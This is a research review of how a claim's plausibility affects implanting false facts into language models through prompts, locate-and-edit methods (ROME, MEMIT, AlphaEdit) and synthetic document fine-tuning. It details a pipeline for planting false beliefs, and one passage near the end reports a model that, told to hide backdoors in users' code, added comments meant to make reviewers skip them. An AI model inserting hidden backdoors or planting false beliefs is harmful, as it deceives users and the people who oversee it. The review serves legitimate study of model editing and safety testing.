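# Plausibility and the uptake of facts edited or implanted into language models

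## Implanting a fact and measuring how plausible it is

Researchers have several ways to change a fact that a language model learned in training. They do this to correct errors, to study how models store knowledge and, in AI safety work, to build test models whose false beliefs they know in advance. Models adopt some changes more fully than others. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained one model on documents in which cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, and another on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. The cake model held to 450°F through nearly a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, in which it considered and rejected the common advice to bake at 350°F. The gravity model used the cubic law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text asserting that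 law and asked what was wrong with the text, it identified the law as false.

The two results are not cleanly comparable because they come from different tests on different base models. The general pattern has better support. Slocum and colleagues found that, of 24 implanted claims, those contradicting basic knowledge of the world were the most brittle. In *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) had already found a similar pattern in older models, where edits tended to work less well when the new fact was less probable beforehand. How to interpret these findings depends on what "implausible" means for a language model, which could be any of several things.

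### Facts, and three ways to implant them

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over the other tokens. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Changing the model's answer means moving probability from one answer to another.

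In much of the editing literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. In "A British Shorthair is a kind of cat", the subject is the British Shorthair, the relation is "is a kind of" and the object is "cat". An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for instance with "dog".

Researchers can implant a fact in three ways. The easiest is to put the false claim in the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the question. This leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best.

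Locate-and-edit methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit find the model weights thought to store a fact and change them so that the model associates the fact's subject with a new object.

The third way is further training, or fine-tuning. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which produced the cake model and the gravity model, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and similar documents that all present the claim as true. The researchers then train the target model to predict that text.

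A triple is too short to specify what follows from some claims. For example, a single sentence stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law leaves open whether the Earth's year changes length or something else preserves it. Slocum and colleagues therefore start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. In the gravity example, Newton publishes the cubic law in the *Principia* in 1687. For AlphaEdit, they had to break these descriptions back down into single-sentence triples. This difference matters when comparing studies, because only the longer descriptions give reasons for the central claim.

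### What "belief" means here

The working definition of "belief" in this research is behavioural: a model believes a claim to the extent that it consistently acts and answers as if the claim were true. Consistency is the most important part of this definition. When Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false claim was true, it did well on open and multiple-choice questions, but its score fell once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. By the same standard, the gravity model believes the cubic law only in part. Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for the wider quality they want to measure: how far an implanted claim carries over into related tasks, how well it withstands challenge, and, beyond behaviour, how closely the model's internal activations for it resemble those for genuine knowledge.

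Philosophers have defended something close to the behavioural definition for people. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version, in which believing a proposition means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that proposition and one's other beliefs were true. Language agents would have beliefs under most of the theories that *AI Wellbeing* surveys. But Stalnaker's definition also requires desires, and it is not obvious what desire a model satisfies when it answers a question about ovens.

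Representationalists also require an internal structure that stands for the proposition. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models have internal representations but argues that this is not enough to show they have beliefs, because beliefs have their own standard of correctness, which not every representation shares. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria that a model's representation should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. No theory of belief is generally accepted, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out, and applying the word to machines risks treating them as more human than they are. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gave an early warning of this risk for "knows" and "thinks" as well as "believes".

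The most troublesome objection to experiments on implanted facts is that a model that acts on a false claim may be playing a role without believing the claim. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a model's beliefs shift with context far more than those of a person or an animal, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports this ambiguity for facts about a model's own situation, and for those facts it claims only a change in behaviour. The ambiguity is greatest for facts given in prompts, but fine-tuning does not remove it.

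One can set aside the deeper question of whether language models really have beliefs by using the term "quasi-beliefs", as Chalmers does in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Whether the gravity model has a belief or a quasi-belief, it uses the cubic law on one test and rejects it on another.

### Measures of plausibility

Prior plausibility is how likely the model finds a claim before anyone tries to implant it. Ge and colleagues measure its opposite, which they call perplexingness, by taking the probability of the new object before the edit:

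perplexingness = −log P(new object | subject, relation)

With natural logarithms, a new answer that the model gives a probability of 0.01 has a perplexingness of 4.6, and one with a probability of 0.000001 has a perplexingness of 13.8. Each tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.3, so large ratios between small probabilities become modest differences on this scale.

Ge and colleagues describe perplexingness as conflict with the categories a model has learned. They contrast a mild edit, "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog", with a severe one, "A cat is a kind of plant". Their formula, however, measures only how improbable the model finds an answer, and an answer can be improbable without conflicting with anything the model has learned. For example, a model may have learned nothing that contradicts the claim that some obscure nineteenth-century botanist was born in Leeds. But Leeds is one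 town among thousands, and if the model gives it a probability of 0.001, the claim scores 6.9 and ranks as more perplexing than an outright contradiction to which the model gives 0.01.

A multiple-choice question avoids most of this problem. Slocum and colleagues take a model that has not yet been trained on the false claim and give it two options, one true and one matching the claim. They normalise the probabilities over the two options and record the log probability of the false one. Suppose the model gives 0.02 to the false option and 0.78 to the true one, with the remainder on other continuations. The false option's normalised probability is 0.02/0.80, or 0.025, and its natural log is −3.7. Averaging over many such questions reduces the effect of how any one question is worded. The botanist's birthplace would now score as fairly plausible, provided the model did not give the true one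 a high probability.

Slocum and colleagues also asked the model to rate each claim from 1 to 10, where 1 meant impossible, 5 meant false but conceivable and 10 meant true. Of all the measures, this rating is closest to the everyday meaning of "plausible", but it depends on how well the model can report its own expectations. They found it the weaker of their two predictors.

They also sorted their 24 claims by hand into four categories. Two of the categories depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.

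| Category | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Contradicts basic scientific or historical knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | A technical falsehood that sounds plausible but fails on inspection | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before-cutoff | A false claim about an event before the cutoff: conceivable, but the training data contradicts it | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
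| After-cutoff | A false claim about an event after the cutoff: nothing in the training data contradicts it | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |

The categories are convenient, but I would not rely much on them alone. Slocum and colleagues drew them up with heuristics meant to track roughly how hard a claim is to implant, so it is not very surprising that egregious claims prove hard to implant. A measure taken from the model before training avoids this circularity. The egregious group is also varied. It includes the cubic law and the claim that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places, but also the cake recipe and an invented habit among programmers of writing "ignore below" in their code. At the other end, some after-cutoff claims hardly need implanting, because the unmodified model already leans towards them.

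In the blog post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a claim's plausibility label can differ widely from the model's prior. The post measures priors with a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and estimates whether a statement is true. Three claims labeled "egregiously false" had priors from 0.09 to 0.94 in two small Llama models. The lowest was for the cake claim in the larger model, and the highest was for the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, which is false but hardly outlandish. However, in the smaller model the probe also gave 0.68 to the claim that the results of mathematics depend on geography. That figure is as much a reason to doubt the probe, or so small a model, as to doubt the label.

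### Three things that "implausible" can mean

Behind these measures lie three different properties, and a claim can have one without the others.

The new answer may simply have a low probability. That is all perplexingness registers, and the botanist from Leeds has this property alone.

The model may also strongly favor a rival answer, and perplexingness does not measure this. If the new answer has a probability of 0.000001, perplexingness is 13.8 whether the old answer has a probability of 0.99 or only 0.3, with the rest scattered over dozens of alternatives. The true story of Dustin Johnson's move appears in a modest number of news reports, while the inverse square law must appear in a vast number of textbooks and worked problems. The multiple-choice measure is sensitive to a strong rival because it compares the two answers, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a weak new answer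 from a strong old one. Ge and colleagues have one piece of evidence that the distinction matters. In early checks on their much smaller models, the probability of the new answer correlated with how editing went, but the probability of the original answer showed no significant correlation.

Finally, many other beliefs may depend on the claim. If the law of gravity were different, the orbits of planets, the tides and the paths of spacecraft would have to change too, or the model would need an explanation for why they don't. A different baking temperature for cakes would mainly affect things like oven settings and kitchen safety rules. None of the measures above captures this difference directly, since a model could give the same low probability to a claim that almost no other beliefs depend on and to one that much of physics depends on.

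The cake claim competes with the well-known figure of 350°F, and the cubic law also has a strong competitor. But few other facts depend on the cake claim, while a great many depend on the cubic law. That might be why the cake claim held up and the cubic law failed under criticism, though two examples from two different tests cannot establish this.

### Refusal or weakness

It is unclear whether something about the model prevents some facts from being implanted, or whether the methods were too weak.

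A method's weakness alone could produce much of the pattern, even if the method affects plausible and implausible answers alike. Suppose a method multiplies the probability of any new answer by a thousand. An answer that starts at 0.0005 ends at 0.5, so the model gives it half the time, while an answer that starts at 0.000001 ends at 0.001, so the model almost never gives it. Fine-tuning on the new answer has the same feature, because training reduces −log P of the target text, which before the first step is the perplexingness. Implausible targets therefore have further to go. If this account is right, more training, or better training, should close the gap.

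Refusal has a counterpart in belief revision theory, the branch of logic that studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. In the classical theory, the success postulate requires the agent to always accept new information. Under credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts new information only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise leaves its beliefs unchanged. Neither rule fits the gravity model well, because it used the cubic law to solve problems but rejected the same law when asked to find the error.

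## Locate-and-edit methods and implausible targets

Locate-and-edit methods are useful for distinguishing whether a model resists an implausible claim or the edit is too weak, because each edit is a short calculation whose steps can all be inspected. If the procedure itself makes implausible claims harder to insert, researchers should be able to find the step responsible.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

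The oldest of the three methods is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It edits transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers and keeps a vector, the hidden state, for each token. Each layer adds to that vector the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time.

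To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Meng and colleagues gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's tokens, so that the model usually no longer gave the right answer. They then restored one internal state at a time and measured how much the right answer's probability recovered. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the feed-forward output in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention output at that token recovered only 1.6. ROME therefore edits a single feed-forward block in the middle of the network.

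That block has two weight matrices. ROME edits only the second, W, which it treats as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector that reaches W when the model processes a subject. The value v = Wk is the output W passes to later layers, including the information retrieved about that subject. To change a fact, ROME alters W so that it returns a different value for that subject's key.

The researchers first compute the subject's key, k∗. They run the model on a set of short random texts that all end with the subject, record the vector entering W at the subject's last token in each text, and average these vectors. The key depends only on the subject, not on the relation or the new object.

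The next step is to find the new value, v∗, an output that makes the model give the new object a high probability after the prompt. Gradient descent adjusts this vector in many small steps to minimise −log P of the new object plus a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "[subject] is a". The penalty is meant to keep the model describing the Space Needle as a tower when the edit moves it to Paris. No weights change during this search.

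The last step inserts the pair:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

Here Ŵ is the edited matrix, and v∗ − Wk∗ is the difference between the value the researchers want and the value W returns for k∗. The matrix C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, estimated from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia, and the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying Ŵ by k∗ gives exactly v∗ because the denominator cancels. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added term is one column times one row, and C⁻¹ keeps the change small in directions that other keys commonly use.

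### How MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) designed MEMIT, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, to insert thousands together. It searches for a change δ to the hidden state that would convey each new fact, then spreads that change over several feed-forward blocks (six of them in the model GPT-J). The update to each block is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

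where K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, R holds the gaps between their wanted and current values, and C₀ stands for the keys already in use, multiplied by a weight λ. Raising λ protects the model's existing behaviour and lowers the success of the edits.

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two methods' objectives is that ROME requires the exact new value, while MEMIT accepts the best compromise between new and old associations. This compromise makes MEMIT's edits less reliable. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) compared long runs of single edits and found that ROME's edits succeeded 100% of the time until the model collapsed. MEMIT's success rate stayed below 100%, but it forgot almost three times fewer of its earlier edits.

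*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) slightly changes MEMIT's formula by multiplying the update by a projection matrix P, which removes any component that would alter the output for a sample of 100,000 facts to be preserved. After 2,000 sequential edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, the new object was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. The protection failed in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), where 1,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits reduced Qwen2.5-7B to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

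### Where plausibility can enter

None of the three update formulas contains the new object's probability. With one fact and one layer, MEMIT's formula produces a fraction a/(1 + a) of the required change, where a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. That fraction depends on the subject's key and on λ, and is the same for a sensible object and an absurd one. AlphaEdit's formula has the same form for a first edit, with a = kᵀPk. If a subject's key lies almost entirely among the directions that AlphaEdit protects, a is close to zero and the edit has little effect, whatever the new claim is.

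Plausibility can matter earlier, because the search for the new value has limits. Meng and colleagues run ROME's search for at most 20 steps and stop sooner if the loss falls to 0.05. If the penalty terms are negligible at that point, the new object has a probability of about 0.95. They also use weight decay to penalize large vectors. For MEMIT on GPT-J, the search runs for 25 steps, and the researchers keep δ shorter than three quarters of the length of the original hidden state. On the larger GPT-NeoX, they use 20 steps and a limit of three tenths. An implausible object starts with more log probability to gain, so its search is more likely to run out of steps or hit the size limit.

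Researchers tune these limits. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) kept MEMIT's size limit at 0.75 for GPT-J but used 0.9 for LLaMA. A claim that fails at 0.75 might succeed at 0.9 in the same model, but that would not seem to reflect a change in the model's receptiveness to the claim.

A low starting probability seems rarely to prevent ROME from implanting a false claim, at least on CounterFact, the standard test set that Meng and colleagues built. CounterFact has 21,919 false claims, each of which replaces the true object of a fact with one that starts out less probable. After ROME edits, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 99.4 in GPT-J.

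The penalty on changes to the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" could matter more. It is the closest thing in ROME to a check on content, because it discourages edits that change how the model classifies the subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris leaves that classification mostly unchanged, but making a cat a kind of plant changes it directly, so the search has to balance the new claim against the penalty. The strength of this effect also depends on the penalty's weight, which the ROME paper gives as 100 and the MEMIT paper lists as 0.0625 for ROME on GPT-J.

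### The first direct study

Ge and colleagues were the first to test directly whether less probable claims are harder to edit into a model. They used three old, small models: GPT-2 Large (2019, 0.8 billion parameters), GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion). They compared ROME and MEMIT with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

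Ge and colleagues measured the perplexingness of 2,000 claims from CounterFact before each edit and again after it, calling the second measurement ineffectiveness. CounterFact draws each false object from the answers to the same relation, replacing a city with a city or a sport with a sport, so few of its claims put something in the wrong category, as calling a cat a plant does. To cover such cases, the researchers built a second set of 198 edits from 99 chains like "British Shorthair, cat, animal". Each chain gives a specific edit (the British Shorthair becomes a kind of dog) and an abstract edit (the cat becomes a kind of plant).

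The table gives Pearson's r between perplexingness and ineffectiveness. A positive value means that claims with a lower probability before the edit also tended to have a lower probability after it.

| Model and test set | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, CounterFact | 0.482 | 0.236 | 0.288 | 0.640 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 0.158 | 0.324 | 0.259 | 0.486 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.062 | 0.076 |
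| GPT-2 Large, hierarchy chains | 0.893 | 0.886 | 0.167 | 0.575 |
| GPT-2 XL, hierarchy chains | 0.860 | 0.856 | 0.148 | 0.381 |
| GPT-J, hierarchy chains | 0.454 | 0.755 | 0.078 (not significant) | −0.019 (not significant) |

All twelve CounterFact correlations are statistically significant, but with 2,000 claims any r above about 0.044 would be. They range from 0.062 to 0.640, so perplexingness accounts for between 0.4% and 41% of the variation in ineffectiveness.

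### What the correlation measures

Ge and colleagues conclude that models resist perplexing knowledge. The correlation between the log probabilities of the same words before and after an intervention cannot establish this, because the two would also correlate if the intervention did little.

Four new objects with starting probabilities of 10⁻², 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ have perplexingness of 4.6, 9.2, 13.8 and 18.4, respectively. The table shows their ineffectiveness after four hypothetical edits.

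| Edit | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 18.4 | 1 |
| Multiplies each probability by 50 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 14.5 | 1 |
| Lifts every object to 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | undefined |
| Lifts them to 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.051 | 0.062 | 0.073 | 0.083 | above 0.99 |

An edit that does nothing gives a perfect correlation, and so does one that gives every object the same boost, even though it treats plausible and implausible claims identically. An edit that lifts every object to the same probability leaves no variation to correlate, and in practice, with a little random noise, r would be near zero. The edit in the last row succeeds every time, with hardly any difference between the best and worst cases, but r is still close to 1 because r doesn't depend on the size of the differences.

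Random failures also produce a correlation. Suppose an edit raises 80% of objects, chosen at random, to 0.95 and leaves the other 20% unchanged. With many claims spread evenly over the four starting probabilities, r is about 0.20. If half the edits fail, r is about 0.38. The correlation arises because the failed edits leave their objects in the original order of probability. Most of the CounterFact values for fine-tuning and LoRA lie between 0.15 and 0.35, so failures unrelated to plausibility could account for them.

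So r partly measures how weak an edit is, and the pattern across methods fits this reading. ROME on GPT-J, which left an average margin of 99.4 points in Meng and colleagues' own tests, has the lowest CounterFact correlation in Ge and colleagues' table. The match is loose, since Ge and colleagues ran their edits with the public library EasyEdit, whose settings may differ. Their results on the hierarchy chains are better evidence. GPT-J gives r = 0.755 with LoRA and −0.019 with MEMIT, although the model, the claims and the claims' prior plausibility are the same. If implausible claims were generally harder to edit into GPT-J, the correlation should have appeared with MEMIT too.

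Ge and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-J's correlations are low because the model is more receptive to new knowledge. They found that, before any edit, it gave the hierarchy claims higher probabilities than the GPT-2 models did. This may be part of the reason, but it does not explain why GPT-J's correlation remains high with LoRA.

A better test would compare gains in log probability. In the second row of the example, every object gains 3.9. If implausibility itself made a claim harder to implant, apart from the claim's low starting probability, the object at 10⁻⁸ would gain less than the object at 10⁻⁴ from the same amount of editing. The correlation can be close to 1 in both situations, so it cannot distinguish them. Ge and colleagues do show that, for most of these methods, improbable claims end up less probable than others. That is a difficulty for anyone who wants to implant such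 a claim, whatever the cause.

### Abstract and specific claims

The hierarchy chains were also meant to test whether abstract facts are harder to edit than specific ones. Before editing, the abstract facts had higher perplexity in all three models. But editing them was significantly less effective in only three of the twelve combinations of model and method: MEMIT on GPT-2 Large, MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and ROME on GPT-2 XL.

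Five of the other nine comparisons appear to favor abstract edits. Ge and colleagues describe a one-sided test of whether specific edits did better, so a p-value near 1 means that the difference ran the other way. The p-values range from 0.958 to 0.989 for fine-tuning and LoRA on the two GPT-2 models, and MEMIT on GPT-J has 0.976. If the researchers ran the test as described, a test in the opposite direction would have found abstract edits significantly easier in all five cases. Fine-tuning therefore implanted a claim like "a cat is a kind of plant" at least as well as a claim about one breed, even though the claim about cats started out less probable. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that conflict with basic categories itself blocks an edit.

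ROME's penalty on changes to the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" may explain the disadvantage for abstract claims. Every claim in the hierarchy set has the form "is a kind of", so the penalty opposes all of them, and presumably opposes a change from animal to plant more strongly than one from cat to dog. *Joint Knowledge Editing* lists a similar penalty among MEMIT's settings. Ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA have no such penalty and show no disadvantage for abstract claims. The GPT-J results do not fit this explanation, because neither ROME nor MEMIT shows the disadvantage on that model. Setting the penalty's weight to zero would be an easy way to test the explanation.

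Ge and colleagues offer another intuition, that an abstract edit has to change more facts, since making cats plants also makes every breed of cat a plant. They note, however, that popular editing methods usually leave such dependent facts unchanged, so these facts don't add to what the edit has to change.

*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) found a more regular difference with MEND, a method that trains a second network to turn a new fact into a weight change. It edited facts at the root, middle and leaves of hierarchies, and leaf facts were usually the easiest to edit. With 1,000 training examples in biology, accuracy was 46.2% at the leaves, 38.9% at the root and 35.1% in the middle. The middle did worse than the root in most comparisons, so difficulty did not simply rise with abstraction. The subject mattered more than the level. With ten training examples, leaf accuracy was 49.4% in economics and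 13.3% in history.

### Common sense and well-known facts

Common-sense claims may be especially hard to edit, because so much else in the training data supports them. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, found that MEMIT did poorly on common-sense judgements when they applied it unchanged. Performance rose when they varied which token of the sentence they edited and improved the choice of layers. Common sense differs from encyclopedic knowledge in having several right answers (an apple can be red or green, but not transparent), so a method designed around one subject and one object may edit the wrong place. The improvement shows that some of the original difficulty came from the method, though common-sense claims may still be harder to edit than others.

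Edits also fail when the new claim is plausible. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to teach GPT-J the correct constellations for 289 stars. Accuracy rose from 53% to 86%, which left about one star in seven wrong. When they tested editing methods by type of relation, every method had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays, even though a claim such as "plays baseball" is plausible for an athlete.

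The strength of the existing fact may matter separately from the improbability of the new one. Ge and colleagues found no sign of this in their early checks, but *LMEnt* (2025) found a clear effect with a different measure and a different kind of edit. It put a false fact such as "The capital of France is Rome" in the prompt and asked for the capital, repeating the test at successive stages of a model's training. The model gave the false answer most often when the subject and the true answer seldom appeared together in the training data. How often the subject appeared with the false answer mattered less. At the first stage tested, after 10,000 training steps, 58% to 78% of these edits succeeded. After roughly one pass through the data, the model had come to resist edits to its strong associations. Because these edits change no weights, they are weak evidence about ROME, but they suggest that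 −log P of the new answer is an incomplete measure of how hard an edit is.

The evidence on popularity is mixed. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) measured a fact's popularity by page views, the number of links to other entities and the number of paths between subject and object. According to a survey, *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024), the results show that edited models revert more easily to the original fact when it is a popular one. They can revert because the edit leaves the old fact in place. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) trained a sparse mask, which switches off selected parts of a network, on a small number of ROME and MEMIT edits, and the mask recovered the original answers for other edited facts as well.

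*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that, in four models, popular facts were more likely than obscure ones to flip from correct to incorrect after an update to a nearby fact. Popular facts can still be harder to replace deliberately, because corrupting a fact is easier than replacing it with a particular falsehood. But popularity is not a general measure of how entrenched a fact is in a model.

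### AlphaEdit on whole narratives

All of these tests use single sentences. Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on a much harder task, inserting the whole description behind each false claim, and in a far larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Another model first rewrote every clause of the description as a separate triple.

The results were poor in every category of plausibility. The edits often implanted one aspect or consequence of the claim without producing a coherent belief. The edited models seldom used the false claim in practical tasks or in reasoning about its effects, and what they had absorbed did not hold up when the researchers challenged it. Slocum and colleagues tried several versions of each technique and reported the best one they found, so careless implementation is unlikely to explain the poor results.

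The form of the edit probably causes some of the trouble. Meng and colleagues note that MEMIT treats "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate facts, and that they did not study mathematical, spatial or procedural knowledge. The law of gravity and cake baking both involve knowledge of that sort.

The formulas suggest a further problem when several clauses of a narrative share a subject. In ROME and MEMIT the key depends only on the subject, and AlphaEdit is a small modification of MEMIT, so ten clauses with the same subject would share a key but each need its own value. If the researchers insert them together, the least-squares solution pulls the matrix towards the average of the ten values. If they insert them one after another, AlphaEdit's protection for earlier edits limits the later ones, so the second edit to the same key gets less than half of the change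 it needs, and the third less than a third. This would fit the finding that one aspect of a claim often took hold while the rest did not. However, this explanation is an inference from the algebra, and the problem would be smaller for clauses whose subjects are worded differently.

AlphaEdit did poorly even with after-cutoff claims, which are among the most plausible, so its failure on these narratives is weak evidence about the effect of plausibility. A method's failures with implausible claims can count as evidence that models resist those claims only if the method succeeds with plausible ones.

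## Fine-tuning on synthetic documents: uptake by plausibility

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) implants plausible claims well, which AlphaEdit failed to do, so SDF's failures with implausible claims are more informative. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to compare SDF's success across levels of plausibility. Wang, Griffin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, adapted the method from earlier safety studies that had used it to build test models.

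### From one description to 40,000 documents

The process starts with the universe context, a description of a world in which the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, including one that market prices follow the Fibonacci sequence because traders unconsciously prefer its ratios. In its six-paragraph context, an invented Dr Elena Marconi discovers the effect in 2018, an analysis of 14 million trades confirms it, brain scans reveal the mechanism, and a hedge fund uses it to improve its predictions by 23%. The later documents can share these names and numbers.

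A language model condenses this description into key facts, short statements of what the target model should come to believe. For each key fact, it lists kinds of document that might naturally mention it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then generates several specific ideas for each kind and writes several documents from each idea. These intermediate steps make the documents more varied, since a model given the same request 40,000 times would probably write many near copies. The 2026 version in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* adds more variety by combining eighteen kinds of document with six styles, three lengths and four ways of treating the fact, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing.

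Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of document variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing the number of distinct prompts behind them. At the low end, the documents were all paraphrases of the universe context. Variety made little difference when the researchers asked the model directly about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirectly related tasks. This fits an earlier result from Wang and colleagues, who found that a million tokens of paraphrases worked about as well as a million tokens of finished documents when they asked the model directly which of two accounts was true.

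Next, a language model criticises and rewrites each draft to remove placeholders such as "[Name here]" and accidental statements of the true fact, and to make the document consistent with the universe context. Wang and colleagues initially reported that this step made a very large difference. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision still helped, but less. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision strengthened belief but a second did not. Consistency and clear restatement of the claim mattered much more than realism, and revision made the documents look more artificial to Claude.

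The finished documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them contain about 20 million tokens. Generating them cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano.

The researchers then fine-tune a model that already answers users' questions. Like the model's original training on text, this training minimises

loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | tag, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of one document. Nothing in this formula rewards the model for asserting the claim to a user. If the model later does so in conversation, it has carried the claim over from one kind of text to another.

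The tag in the formula is a short marker at the start of every synthetic document. The model receives the tag as input, but the tag is masked from the loss, so the model does not learn to produce it. The model can learn that text after the tag tends to be about Fibonacci trading without learning to bring up the subject everywhere. For the same purpose, Slocum and colleagues also mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, which rarely mention the subject.

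### The first comparison by plausibility

Wang and colleagues tested twelve false claims in three groups.

| Group | False claims, with the truth in brackets |
|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | The singer Liam Payne survived an allergic reaction (he died in a fall); a Jeju Air plane landed safely at Muan (it crashed); President Trump announced a $5 billion AI project called Gateway (a $500 billion project called Stargate); the head of UnitedHealthcare survived an attack (a gunman killed him) |
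| Before the knowledge cutoff | The killer of Cash App's founder acted over cryptocurrency regulation (over the founder's relationship with his sister); a judge upheld Elon Musk's Tesla pay package (she struck it down); Saudi Arabia is one of twelve bidders for the 2034 World Cup (the only bidder); Daniel Penny helped Jordan Neely on the New York subway (he put him in a chokehold, and Neely died) |
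| Egregious | Cakes need a 450°F oven and frozen butter; gravity follows an inverse cube law; astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024; the results of mathematics depend on location |

The main model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, fine-tuned on 40,000 documents. The comparison was repeated on Llama 3.3 70B, R1 Distill 70B (a version of Llama trained to reason at length) and GPT-4o mini.

Four tests measured belief. MCQ Knowledge consists of four-option questions about details of the false story. MCQ Distinguish questions have one true and one false option. In Open-Ended Belief, the model answers freely and another language model judges whether the answer fits the false claim or the true one. In Generative Distinguish, the hardest test, the model sees both the false universe context and a matching true one, and must reason about which is more likely.

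In every group, trained models favored the false claims on the two multiple-choice tests and the open questions. The models' scores on Generative Distinguish were highest for the after-cutoff group, lower for the before-cutoff group, and lowest for the egregious group. Wang and colleagues concluded that SDF inserts all but the most implausible facts.

The tests could give conflicting results for a single claim. Haiku solved physics problems with the cubic law but rejected it on Generative Distinguish, much like the Llama model described earlier. The results differed more for a thirteenth claim, that human reviewers always skip code beneath a comment telling them to ignore it. Wang and colleagues trained Haiku on this claim, then instructed it in a system prompt to hide backdoors in users' code. Haiku sometimes added such comments, although its Generative Distinguish score for the claim was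 near zero. However, putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect, so this behavior is weak evidence that the training implanted a belief. Slocum and colleagues later used a similar claim with Llama, and it scored 80% on open questions.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of these results, argues that measurement is the core problem in this research because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. If that is right, the effect of plausibility has to be stated separately for each test. In Wang and colleagues' results, the effect is clearest when the model is shown both the true and the false account and has time to reason.

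The after-cutoff results need careful interpretation because the unmodified models sometimes chose the false option. Wang and colleagues picked newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, and in all four cases the false version is the more ordinary one. A model that has no information about the flight to Muan should already assign a higher probability to a safe landing than to a crash, so training on the false version has little to change.

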